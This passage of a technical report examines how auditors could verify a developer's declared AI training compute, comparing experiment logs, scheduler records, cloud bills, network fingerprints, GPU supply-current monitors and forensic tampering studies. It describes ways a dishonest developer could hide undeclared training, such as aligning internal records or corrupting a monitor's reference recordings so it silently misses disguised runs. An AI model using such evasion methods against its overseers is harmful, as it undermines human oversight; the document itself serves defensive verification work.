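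In the example run, lowering the MFU from 40% to 39% increases the GPU-hours needed for the declared run by about 790. An error of one percentage point could therefore hide a run the size of Evon's. Compute accounting is much better suited to detecting something the size of Beam's reinforcement learning, which took millions of GPU-hours.

Published totals also leave out a lot of legitimate work. The Evon list excludes tests, retries, discarded runs, experiments with data mixtures, and research branches that the company didn't release, including further reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues report 1,697 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of their two models, or 2,472 with failed attempts. An auditor who compared the lower figure with the cluster's total would find 775 hours unaccounted for, though the developer should be able to explain them. The developer should account for such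 work job by job, because a single line for "experiments" could cover almost anything.

### Slow training or a second run?

The 38,400 allocated GPU-hours in the example are equivalent to 150 hours on all 32 nodes. Two quite different accounts fit them:

| | Slow pretraining | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the declared run | 150 hours | 121 hours |
| Time on other work | None | 29 hours |
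| MFU of the declared run | 32% | 40% |
| Average utilization over 150 hours | 32% | About 34% |
| Nodes and hours in the scheduler record | 32 nodes for 150 hours | 32 nodes for 150 hours |

Without token or operation counts, the scheduler record can't distinguish between these accounts. If the work ran in a single job, the two records could match in every relevant field. If the reinforcement learning ran as a separate job, the auditor would see another entry, but its name could be misleading and its low throughput would look like that of an inefficient experiment.

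Average utilization doesn't help much either. The two accounts differ by less than two percentage points, which is well within the usual gap between GPU counters and the logged MFU.

Utilization readings over time are far more informative than an average over the whole job, which would hide a drop partway through. A slow pretraining run should stay near 32% throughout, apart from pauses for checkpoints and restarts. In the other account, utilization would be about 40% for 121 hours and then drop to about 7%. The auditor should ask the cluster's operator for the original readings from each GPU, at the shortest interval available.

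The experiment log should differ as well. A run that took 150 hours over 250,000 steps averaged 2.16 seconds per step, while the faster run averaged 1.74. This test is useful if the auditor can confirm the step times from another source, such as the checkpoint arrival times in the storage logs.

### Records that outsiders can hold

The developer has less control over records made by another organisation. Three kinds of outside record are promising, although two are still at the stage of designs and small experiments.

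#### Bills and allocation logs

A company that rents its GPUs leaves records with the cloud provider. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes using these records in "compute provisioning audits" to check how much computing foreign cloud companies supply to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald wrote it for the US agency that enforces export controls on AI chips.

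The provider would collect its allocation logs, its billing or usage records for each customer, and any utilization or power readings it has. It would convert the hours into FLOP, add up each customer's jobs, and check the sum against the total hours billed. Twice a year it would report the results to the agency or accredited auditors. Avellar and Grunewald think this could be in place within about a year, and rate its likely effectiveness as medium. US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, so a wider requirement would need a new legal basis or conditions on chip sales.

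GPU-hours are more useful to an auditor than FLOP. If the provider billed 38,400 GPU-hours and the developer's scheduler printout shows 30,900, then 7,500 are missing from the printout, and the auditor doesn't need to assume an MFU to see this. Converting hours to FLOP brings back the uncertainty about utilization. The proposal allows the provider to use a default value when it can't measure utilization, and the same bill would come to 5.5 × 10²² FLOP at 40% and 6.8 × 10²² at 50%.

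A bill covers only one provider, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that a customer could divide its work among several. They recommend that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They also suggest auditing only customers above some threshold of use, which would keep costs down but might exempt a run of a few hundred GPU-hours. A developer that owns its data center has no bill to check. The closest substitute may be an electricity meter on each server's power supply, which Baker and colleagues suggest for counting active chip-hours.

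#### Network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center without revealing it to the auditor. A device on the outgoing and incoming lines calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The auditor keeps the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the auditor can pick a hash and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work could have produced it.

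Random checks can be efficient. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks and one false record in a thousand, that probability is 96%. But the weights from a hidden training run may make up much less than a thousandth of the traffic. The example model's weights fill only 14 GB at two bytes each, and a busy data center could send out far more in a day. An auditor would do well to check large outgoing transfers individually, as well as the random sample.

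The design is meant to stop a developer from secretly taking results out of the data center, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent hidden computing. A developer could run reinforcement learning behind the device for weeks and produce a model that stays inside. If the developer then used that model to answer customers, the answers would leave as ordinary traffic, and the auditor could detect them only by checking whether the declared model gives the same answers. The device also depends on physical monitoring of the building, since it can't record traffic on a line that nobody knows about. It is only a specification so far, but the team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

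#### Supply current

The best experimental evidence for matching signatures comes from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clamped a current sensor around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A detector learned the patterns of the permitted work, inference and idling, without any examples of training. It raised an alarm when the current didn't match those patterns.

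On the test day, Kimpson alternated inference with 188 complete episodes of hidden training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In separate recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows for each of five general ways of disguising training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

If that false-alarm rate held for a sensor on every GPU in a cluster, 38,400 GPU-hours would produce more than 4,000 false alarms. An auditor would have to look for alarms on many GPUs at once, which is reasonable because the GPUs in a large training job work together. The rate is also very uncertain, because the 8.8 hours included less than half an hour of inference.

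The method depends on the reference recordings of permitted work, and some mistakes in them are harder to notice than others. When the reference contained no idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which anyone would have noticed. The detector learns from one part of the reference, and the other part sets the alarm threshold. When only the second part contained idling, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on permitted work, so its alarms gave no sign of the mistake.

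An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training during the reference recording. Kimpson found that a small share of training in the threshold recordings was enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely. The auditor therefore has to witness the recording and make sure the GPU does only the permitted work. One session isn't enough, because a reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days.

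The auditor should also run known training periodically to check that the monitor flags it. A test with ordinary training would have exposed the monitor with the missing idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17% of such training. It would not have exposed the monitor with the corrupted threshold, because it still flagged ordinary training and missed only disguised training. The test runs therefore need to resemble the hidden work the auditor is worried about.

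Kimpson tested a 168-million-parameter model on a single GPU, with inference as the permitted work and ordinary training as the hidden work. In the regulator's example, the developer declared pretraining, and the hidden work would be reinforcement learning. If pretraining were the only permitted work, long periods of text generation should look unusual. But most developers also run inference, and once the reference includes it, the generation phase could pass as permitted, leaving only the short updates to detect. The 188 detections may not carry over to this case, which has not been tested.

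An alarm also indicates only that the GPU did something outside the declaration, which could be a harmless scientific calculation. The detector even flagged a run that carried out training steps but discarded every update, so the model never changed. The auditor would still need the job records, the storage logs and an explanation from the developer to work out what the GPU had done.

### Chips outside the total

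Compute accounting covers only the machines the auditor knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. It concludes that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable sooner than monitoring known ones. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

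According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images can reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A run like Evon's reinforcement learning needs far less power. Its 763 GPU-hours would take about four days on one eight-GPU server, which could be in an ordinary office or rented under another name.

Even a perfect account of the declared cluster can't rule out that the developer copied the final checkpoint and trained it further somewhere else. If the developer then released that model, comparing its weights with the checkpoint would still show a difference.

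## Why do honest records disagree, and what should an auditor make of a mismatch?

Large training runs crash often, and each crash leaves small mismatches among the experiment log, the scheduler record and the checkpoints. An auditor who treated every mismatch as a sign of concealment would accuse almost every developer. But a developer can also falsely blame a mismatch on a crash, so the auditor needs to know how often runs crash and what evidence a crash leaves.

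### How often runs crash

Over 11 months in 2023 and 2024, Kokolis and colleagues counted 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days on one of Meta's research clusters and 2.34 on the other. (A node-day is one node running for one day.) Newer figures are similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a 504-GPU cluster that several companies used to train a 102-billion-parameter model. The cluster's experiment tracker recorded 23 abnormal endings in 1,294 hours of training on 60 nodes, or 7.1 per 1,000 node-days.

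The example run used 32 nodes for about five days, or 161 node-days:

| Cluster | Failures per 1,000 node-days | Expected in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, larger research cluster | 6.50 | 1.0 |
| Meta, smaller research cluster | 2.34 | 0.4 |
| Meta, 32,000-GPU job | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 7.1 | 1.1 |

One crash would therefore be unremarkable, and so would none. Failure rates vary widely around the averages, though. On Meta's larger cluster the rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5, and one 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times. Recorded failures can also jump when the operator adds a health check that detects faults nobody noticed before.

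Even the number of failures depends on what is counted. For the same 55 days, Lablup gives 23 abnormal endings from the tracker, 17 failure events from the hardware records and, after a closer analysis, 21 failures of individual nodes in 14 interruptions. All of these counts are correct. Two nodes can fail in one interruption, and a software fault or an operator can also end a run. An auditor should therefore match events by time instead of comparing totals.

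Job counts can differ even more. Lablup found 224 multi-node sessions in 73 days of operating logs, but most never reached training. Of the 104 sessions that people started by hand, only 13 reached it. After one successful stretch of training, the automatic retry system failed 30 times in a row. So an honest scheduler record can have hundreds of entries when the experiment log has only two dozen runs.

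### One restart in three records

Suppose the example run's job starts at midnight on Monday and takes its first step at 00:15. Early on Wednesday, a node fails. The other GPUs wait ten minutes for it before the job ends, the scheduler takes five minutes to find a replacement, and the program takes 15 minutes to load. (Kokolis and colleagues assume 5 to 20 minutes for this last stage, and Lablup measured an average of 33.)

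| Wednesday | Experiment log | Scheduler record | Checkpoint folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:35 | Step 100,000 | Job running on 32 nodes | File for step 100,000 |
| 00:52 | Step 100,600, then nothing | Job still running | |
| 01:02 | | Job ends: node failure | |
| 01:07 | | Job restarts with one new node | |
| 01:22 | Step 100,001 again | Job running | |
| 01:40 | Step 100,600 again | Job running | |
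| 01:51 | Step 101,000 | Job running | File for step 101,000 |

The log has 250,600 entries for a run of 250,000 steps, and two checkpoints are 76 minutes apart instead of the usual 29. The extra 47 minutes consist of 17 minutes of repeated steps, 10 of waiting, 5 in the queue and 15 of loading.

The GPU-hours are consistent too. The two jobs used 31,178 GPU-hours, while 250,000 steps at 1.74 seconds each need only 30,933. Of the 245 extra GPU-hours, 74 went to repeated steps, 43 to the wait, and 128 to loading the program twice. Time in the queue uses no GPU-hours.

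The sequence counter should rewind along with the weights, so at step 101,000 it should read 103.4 million sequences. A reading of 104.0 million would mean the program had counted the repeated steps twice.

The auditor can also compare the two sets of losses recorded for the repeated steps. If the program returned to the same place in the data and processed the same 600 batches again, the losses should rise and fall together and nearly match. If it continued with different data, the average loss should be similar, but the step-to-step fluctuations should not match.

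Some of this evidence can easily go missing. Weights & Biases limits writing to earlier steps, so a resumed log may lack the second set of 600. A default Slurm printout would omit the first 49 hours.

### Restarts in two public runs

Meta published a logbook for OPT-175B, a language model it trained on 992 GPUs in late 2021. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts over two months and more than 100 replaced machines. It estimates more than 70 automatic restarts from the difference between those counts. An auditor could make the same estimate, though it assumes roughly one replaced machine per restart.

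The page *OPT-175B*, on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, is an outside attempt to reconcile the published totals. It divides the total computing by the reported speed of 147 teraFLOP/s per GPU and concludes that training was running for only 51.7–58.9% of the period. (Recalculating from the same figures gives about 52–61%.) The range is wide because sources disagree on the number of GPUs (992 or 1,024) and the length of training (56 or 63 days). Zhang and colleagues give 147 as the highest speed reached, so the GPUs may have been busy for longer than these percentages suggest. The seven-day difference in training length represents about 167,000 GPU-hours, so an auditor would have to look for an explanation, which may be in the 114-page logbook.

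BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, is harder to check from its totals. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports about a million compute hours over 3.5 months, on 384 GPUs with 32 spares. Running 384 GPUs for the full 3.5 months comes to 980,000 hours, so the published figure probably includes any time lost to restarts and can't be used to work out how much was lost. The experiment logs are more useful because a reader can compare the entries with the date each batch was uploaded. BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022), the project's public log folder, shows several dated uploads on a single day.

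### Other innocent causes

Some training programs no longer stop when a node fails. In the method Salpekar and colleagues describe, the GPUs work in large groups, and a group with a failed node drops out while the others continue training. The failure may not end the job, but the affected steps use less data, so steps × batch size overstates the number of tokens trained on.

Honest operators can also accumulate GPU-hours without doing any training. On the cluster that Lablup describes, operators kept suspect nodes out of large jobs by starting small placeholder jobs on them. On one eight-GPU node, these jobs overlapped with 793 hours of the time it was excluded, or about 6,300 GPU-hours. Before the team fixed a storage problem, starting a 60-node job took more than eight hours, which used at least 3,840 GPU-hours without any training steps.

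Developers also sometimes rerun steps deliberately. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, around 4.5% of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging. At that rate, the example run would have computed about 11,800 extra steps and used 1,460 more GPU-hours.

A fall in throughput may come from maintenance. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a case in which a diagnostic tool accidentally removed a setting that had fixed the GPUs' clock speed. The GPUs slowed down, and MFU dropped.

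People also change settings during a run. When OPT-175B's loss shot up, its engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They tightened the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, briefly switched to a different optimizer, and updated the training software. An auditor comparing the run with its original plan would find many differences. Zhang and colleagues published the actual learning-rate curve next to a chart of the model's error on held-out text, which shows the effects of these changes.

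An auditor can infer checkpoint deletions from storage totals. Lablup detected 523 saves of about 1.3 TB each, or 677 TB in total, but the storage in use grew by only about 513 TB. The team must have deleted or moved data equivalent to about 125 checkpoints.

Clocks and sampling cause smaller mismatches. If one system uses Korean time and another uses UTC, their timestamps for the same event will differ by nine hours. A constant difference is harmless, but one that varies from event to event needs another explanation. Lablup's monitors took a reading every 30 seconds, so the team had to estimate the length of a typical save, about 18 seconds, from how many readings it affected.

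Finally, people mix up units. Hugging Face gives 329 GB for BLOOM's two-byte weights, although 176 billion parameters should take up 352 GB. The figures agree if its gigabyte is 2³⁰ bytes, which is 7% more than a billion. Lablup says failed retries used 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. But 2.7% of the 1,294-hour training time is 35 hours for the whole 480-GPU job, so the retries probably used about 16,800 GPU-hours.

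### Errors that don't show in the log

BLOOM's loss curve looked healthy while copies of certain small layers, which should have stayed identical across several GPUs, drifted apart. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues) explains that a programming error applied the limit on gradient size to only one GPU in each group. The BLOOM team took ten days to notice the problem and four more to diagnose and fix it.

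An auditor who finds such differences in a checkpoint might suspect that someone edited the weights, but can easily test the innocent explanation. If it is correct, the differences should affect only the layers with copies and begin at a step where the logged gradient was large enough to trigger the limit.

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from correct training programs, for example that certain weights must match, and checks whether another program follows them as it trains. They reproduced 20 real errors of this kind, and TrainCheck detected 18 within one step. The existing methods they compared it with, including monitoring loss and accuracy, found three. TrainCheck has to run during training, so an auditor can't apply it to an old run, but a developer that used it would have another record to show the auditor.

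Faulty hardware can also corrupt weights without stopping the job. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 interruptions to numerical faults on just seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. That would cause a spike in the distance between checkpoints, and an auditor could mistake the spike for undeclared training.

### How to handle a mismatch

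The auditor should set tolerances before seeing the records. Otherwise they will be tempted to choose ones that clear a developer they trust or condemn one they don't.

The tests of token totals (to within one step), checkpoint counters and minimum job length are exact. The rule that no file can appear before its step is also exact once the clocks are aligned. Any failure of these tests needs an explanation, however small. Tests of GPU-hours, MFU, jitter and distance between checkpoints are approximate, so a difference matters only if it is larger than honest runs usually produce.

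An auditor can estimate a tolerance for GPU-hours from the failure rates. At Meta's higher rate, the example run has only about a 2% chance of more than three crashes. A bad crash might waste 72 minutes, with 29 spent repeating steps, 10 waiting and 33 loading. That is 307 GPU-hours, so three such crashes would use up about 920 GPU-hours, or 3% of the run.

However, 920 GPU-hours is more than the 763 that Evon's reinforcement learning used, so a general 3% allowance for crashes could hide a small undeclared run. The auditor should therefore allow hours only for crashes that the developer can list individually. The same rule works for large discrepancies. To blame crashes for the 7,500 unexplained GPU-hours in the example, the developer would need about 24 bad crashes. This is possible, but the scheduler record would need an entry for each one, and the gaps between checkpoints would have to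 match.

When a test fails, the auditor should ask for an explanation that predicts something in a record the developer hasn't yet discussed, then get that record directly from whoever runs the system:

| Explanation | What the auditor should find elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A node failed | A different node in the next job, and a failed health check or repair ticket for the old one |
| The clocks differed | The same time difference for every event |
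| A job was only a placeholder | Idle power readings from that node throughout |
| The GPUs slowed down | Lower clock-speed readings from the same moment |
| Someone lowered the learning rate | The new value in later checkpoints, and a response in the loss |
| A cleanup program deleted checkpoints | Regular deletions in the storage logs |

An explanation that accounts only for the mismatch itself is worth very little, because anyone can invent one afterwards.

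A missing trace doesn't prove that a reported failure didn't happen, because real failures are often badly documented. Kokolis and colleagues couldn't identify a cause for many hardware failures. On the larger Meta cluster, the GPU had recorded no matching error in 57% of the cases where a health check found a broken connection to it. The auditor should ask for several possible traces and be prepared to leave some mismatches unresolved.

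### How many false alarms to expect

If an auditor applies 40 independent tests to an honest training run, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The average number of false alarms is two.

How much weight an alarm deserves also depends on how common false accounts are. Suppose 2 in every 100 runs have a false account. The 40 loose tests would flag about 85 of the 98 honest runs and, at best, both of the runs with false accounts. At most 2 of the 87 flagged runs, or 2.3%, would then have a false account, barely more than the 2% among all runs.

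If the auditor tightens each test until its false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the tests flag only about four honest runs. Even if the tighter tests catch only one of the two false accounts, about one flagged run in five is a real case. That justifies a closer look but is far from proof.

Alarms aren't independent. The restart described above could set off tests of step numbers, node lists, GPU-hours and file times, all because of one broken node. TrainCheck raised 100 alarms when Jiang and colleagues applied it to one faulty program. Fifty-two were correct, nearly all because the optimizer had not been set up with the model's weights. The other 48 were false, and 26 of them came from a single rule about an operation that the program's model doesn't use. An auditor should group alarms by cause before deciding how worrying they are.

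Loose tests are still worthwhile if the follow-up is quick. During training, Google immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements, about 0.25% of steps. Only 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, but the false alarms were acceptable because repeating a step takes little time.

### What reviewers do now

There may be no published outside audit of a large training run that compared all three records. Lablup's analysis comes closest. It matched abnormal endings in the tracker with checkpoint saves detected from storage traffic, and also studied the scheduler's sessions. But the cluster's operators did the analysis themselves to reduce downtime, not to test anyone's account of the training.

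Academic conferences have started asking for some of the same evidence. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, required a compute form with every 2026 submission. Only the hardware description and a final confirmation were mandatory. Authors could also report their GPU-hours, estimated from cloud bills or cluster logs, and submit anonymized Weights & Biases logs to be considered for an award. Those who didn't want to share figures could explain why instead. CVPR said the data would not affect acceptance and withheld it from reviewers, so they couldn't compare a paper's claims with its logs.

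Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) propose in *Position* that authors submit logs for their main experiments and that reviewers rate them as consistent with the paper, inconclusive or inconsistent, with "unavailable" as the default. The logs would include the model size, dataset size, compute used, training settings and loss curve. Reviewers would, for example, compare the number of passes through the data with the batch size and step count to check whether the run used more training data than the paper declares.

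The "inconclusive" rating would also be useful in an audit, because many mismatches will receive it. But the proposal doesn't ask for scheduler records, so reviewers would be comparing the authors' paper with the authors' own log. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that a good rating wouldn't certify that the results are authentic.

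## How many independent records must a forger keep consistent?

For a single training run, a forger usually has to keep between two and four independent records consistent, however many files the auditor collects, because a few programs write nearly all of the files and a few people control those programs. Independence here is measured by how many separate parties would have to alter their records, or miss something, for a false account to go undetected.

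### One false statement against fifteen records

Suppose the developer says the example run stopped at step 200,000, when it ran to step 250,000. At 1.74 seconds each, the hidden 50,000 steps took 24 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 6,200 GPU-hours. They also used 210 billion tokens, a fifth of the run's total.

An auditor with access to everything could find at least fifteen records that conflict with this account or leave a day of computing to explain:

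| Record | What it contains | Who controls it | Derived from another record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment log | 50,000 further steps | Research team | No |
| Charts and summary figures | The true final step and loss | Research team | Yes, from the experiment log |
| Tracker's GPU readings | 24 more hours of activity | Research team | No, but in the same account as the log |
| Console output | Messages after step 200,000 | Research team | Same program as the log |
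| Checkpoints | 50 more files, 4.2 TB in all | Research team, storage administrators | Same program as the log |
| Counters in the checkpoints | Up to 256 million sequences | Research team, storage administrators | Same program as the log |
| Scheduler record | 121 hours of jobs, where 97 would be enough | Cluster administrators | No |
| Internal usage reports | 6,200 more GPU-hours | Cluster administrators | Yes, from the scheduler record |
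| Storage logs | 50 more arrivals | Cluster administrators | No |
| Health checks | 32 nodes in service for another day | Cluster administrators | No |
| Network counters | Another day of training traffic | Cluster administrators | No |
| Operator's GPU monitoring | Another day of high power draw | Cluster administrators | No |
| Cloud bill | 6,200 more GPU-hours | Cloud provider | No |
| Electricity meter | Up to 4.3 megawatt-hours for the GPUs alone | Electricity supplier or landlord | No |
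| Copies already handed over | Later weights, or a log that continues past step 200,000 | Whoever received them | Yes, but the developer can no longer change them |

Some of these records are very large. A tracker that samples the power draw of all 256 GPUs every 15 seconds would take about 1.5 million readings during the hidden day. But the research team controls the account that holds these records, so they are weak evidence if the team is dishonest.

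Five parties control the records in the table, but few audits will have records from all five. A developer that rents its machines usually has no electricity meter of its own, and one that owns its data center has no cloud bill.

The number of independent records also depends on whom the auditor suspects. If a few researchers are hiding something from their employer, the cluster administrators' records count as independent of theirs. If the company is giving the false account, the researchers and administrators both work for it, so the first twelve records in the table count as one.

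| Who may be giving the false account | Circumstances | Separate parties |
|---|---|---|
| The research team only | Rented machines, model released | 4: team, administrators, cloud provider, recipients |
| The whole company | Rented machines, model released | 3: company, cloud provider, recipients |
| The whole company | Own data center, model released | 3: company, electricity supplier, recipients |
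| The whole company | Own data center, nothing handed over | 2: company, electricity supplier |

A regulator checking a company's declaration should normally use one of the last three rows. Even then, the outside parties may not be fully independent. For example, a cloud provider that has invested in the developer has a reason to accept the developer's version of events.

### Records the developer can't change

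A developer can't edit its provider's invoices or the weights on a customer's computer, so it has to make its account fit them. The auditor should therefore collect these records first, preferably before the developer knows what they will be compared with.

Suppose the cloud provider charges by the hour and billed for 121 hours on 32 nodes. At the logged speed, 200,000 steps take only 97 hours, so the developer has to explain the other 24. If it makes a second false statement, that the code was slow, each step must have taken 2.18 seconds, at an MFU of 32%. That is believable on its own, but checkpoints would then have reached storage every 36 minutes, and the storage records show one every 29 minutes.

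Other outside records would not show the hidden day. A bill for reserved machines is the same whether they are busy or idle. A building's power meter is not much better, because 256 H100s at their rated 700 watts draw 179 kilowatts, less than 2% of the load of a 10-megawatt data center.

Copies that have left the company can be the most informative, because they may contain steps and weights as well as hours. If the developer released the model from step 250,000, its weights won't match the checkpoint from step 200,000. The released model will also have the lower loss that comes after the learning rate drops, although the declared run ended before that drop began. But if the developer released the earlier model and kept the later one private, the public copy will fit the false account.

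Old copies of records have helped expose a falsification even when the suspects had a state's resources. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) describes the World Anti-Doping Agency's case against its Russian counterpart. Examiners recovered earlier versions of the databases and compared them to find altered, added or deleted entries.

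An auditor can arrange for useful copies in advance, for example by having the developer send an outsider a checksum, or hash, of each checkpoint as soon as the program writes it. The checksum would reveal almost nothing about the model. But Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* that a checksum can't protect against changes made before it was calculated. Sending checksums regularly during the run is therefore much better than sending them only at the end.

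### The arithmetic of shared control

Suppose the auditor has five tests, and each would miss the lie half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If one administrator controls the records behind all five tests and has made them agree, the tests succeed or fail together, and the chance can stay at 50%.

| Separate parties controlling the five records | Chance that every test misses the lie |
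|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 3.1% |

The auditor often won't know whether someone has aligned the records. Say there is a 20% chance that one person has done so, and an 80% chance that the tests are independent. The chance that all five miss the lie is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 3.1%, or 12.5%, four times the figure for full independence. Adding more tests of the same kind hardly helps. Even with a hundred tests, the chance is still about 10%, because the 0.2 × 50% term doesn't shrink.

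One outside record that nobody in the company can alter can do more. If it also fails to expose the lie half the time, it cuts the risk from 12.5% to 6.3%. If it fails only one time in ten, the risk falls to 5%, even if all five internal records fail whenever one does.

An independent record is useless, though, if checking it can't reveal the lie. A separate company issues the bill for reserved machines, but the bill would never show the hidden steps.

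These miss rates are invented, and no one seems to have measured real ones for training records. The comparison between dependent and independent tests doesn't rely on the exact numbers.

By the same reasoning, an auditor may learn little from a clean result. Suppose that 2 in every 100 developers give a false account, and that honest developers can explain all their mismatches. Five independent tests would pass the 98 true accounts and an average of 0.06 false ones, so a developer that passed would have a 0.06% chance of lying. If one party controlled all five records, the tests would pass one of the two false accounts, and the chance would be 1%, the same as after the first test alone.

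Dependent records are more useful when they disagree. If the experiment log ends at step 200,000 but the console output continues to step 250,000, the developer needs to explain the difference, even though the same program wrote both.

### Casey's scale for digital evidence

Criminal investigators also have to decide how far to trust records that a suspect could have changed. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, proposed a scale from C0 to C6 because the uncertainty in most computer records is too hard to calculate. The examples below apply it to a training run:

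| Level | Casey's description, shortened | Verdict | Possible example from an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Incorrect | A checkpoint dated before the cluster existed |
| C1 | Highly questionable | Highly uncertain | An experiment log with signs of tampering |
| C2 | One source, unprotected against tampering | Somewhat uncertain | The experiment log alone |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but too little evidence or unexplained inconsistencies | Possible | A scheduler record that leaves 24 hours unexplained |
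| C4 | Protected against tampering, or several independent sources that agree but lack protection | Probable | An experiment log and scheduler record that agree and have separate administrators |
| C5 | Several independent, protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain | The provider's bill, checksums deposited during the run and the released weights all agree |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain | None |

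Casey thought in 2002 that no digital evidence could reach C6. A more recent version of the scale, in the teaching slides *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing* (Casey, 2025), is stricter at C4, where it seems to require both independent sources and strong resistance to tampering. An experiment log and scheduler record that agree might no longer qualify for C4, because the company can edit both.

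According to the slides, examiners should also weigh the evidence against competing explanations. In the example, 121 hours of jobs fit both a slow run of 200,000 steps and a normal run of 250,000, so the scheduler record doesn't favor either. *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment*, by AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha, combines Casey's scale with Bayesian reasoning, which updates the probability of each explanation as evidence arrives.

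In one of Casey's cases, two seemingly separate records depended on the same computer. A murder suspect's alibi in 1995 depended on when someone last configured a network device at work. The device had no clock and took the time from a computer that the suspect controlled, which also held the only log of the change. Investigators hadn't collected the computer, so they couldn't establish whether the time was genuine. Casey rates the evidence C2.

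Independent records can also clear someone. In a harassment case, a login record suggested that the suspect had been connected for more than five days, including the time of one offence. A separate record of running programs showed no activity from that account. The system had failed to record the suspect's logout.

The scale rates data, and even good data can support a wrong conclusion. Casey describes officers who correctly traced an intrusion to a house in California, but found only a frightened owner whose computer had been hacked by an intruder somewhere else. A scheduler record, a cloud bill and a power meter could all show that 32 nodes ran for 121 hours without showing what the nodes computed.

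#### Scoring resistance to tampering

An auditor who uses the scale still has to judge how hard each record would be to change. The framework by Vanini and colleagues breaks this down into seven factors:

- whether the user can see the record
- whether they have permission to change it
- whether the machine has software that can edit it
- whether there are traces of someone accessing it
- whether it is encrypted
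- what file format it uses
- how regularly its data is organised

Each factor gets a score from 1 (low concern) to 3 (high concern). The framework doesn't add up the scores, because a 3 for visibility isn't equivalent to a 3 for permissions.

The same file can score very differently on two machines. A Windows log of connected devices scored 3 for visibility, permissions and editing software on a home computer, but 1 for all three on a company computer with restricted access.

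For a training run, a research team that can edit the tracker but not the scheduler's database would have a permission score of 3 for the tracker and 1 for the database. If the team also administers the cluster, both scores would be 3.

The framework's worked examples don't score outside sources, such as server logs held elsewhere. Its simple scores are intended for ordinary investigations, and Vanini and colleagues say that investigations of highly advanced attackers would need a finer scale.

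### What happened when people forged evidence

The 50% figure for a single administrator assumes they can make all the records agree. In experiments, people with full control over the evidence usually failed to do so.

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) gave graduate students a copy of a computer's disk. The students had to make it look as if someone had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures from it. Each student then examined one disk, either another student's forgery or an original from a computer that really had visited the site. They identified all six forgeries in the first round.

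In a second round, the students could change the disk only by writing a program for someone else to run. They had less control, so the work took more effort, and this time the analysts classified every disk correctly.

Hösch's talk *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence* reports that students needed an average of 680 minutes to identify a forgery and 386 to confirm an original, but every forgery took longer to make than to detect. One forger deleted log files, and the analyst could see that someone had interfered but took longer than anyone else because proof was hard to find. Another analyst wrongly rejected an original because its logs showed that clock synchronization was off, which had nothing to do with tampering.

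In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) repeated the experiment with copies of a computer's working memory. The students had to add evidence of a connection to an illegal website's server. They spent an average of 927 minutes on each forgery, compared with 532 for the disks. Analysts needed 375 minutes to identify a forgery. A typical mistake was changing a time in one place but leaving a related time unchanged.

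Hiding 50,000 steps means removing evidence, which analysts may find harder to detect. In three later experiments, Schneider and colleagues asked people to remove traces of a website visit without making the disk look suspicious. The results of all seven experiments are:

| Task | Analysts | Forgeries caught | Originals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add evidence to a disk | 11 students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
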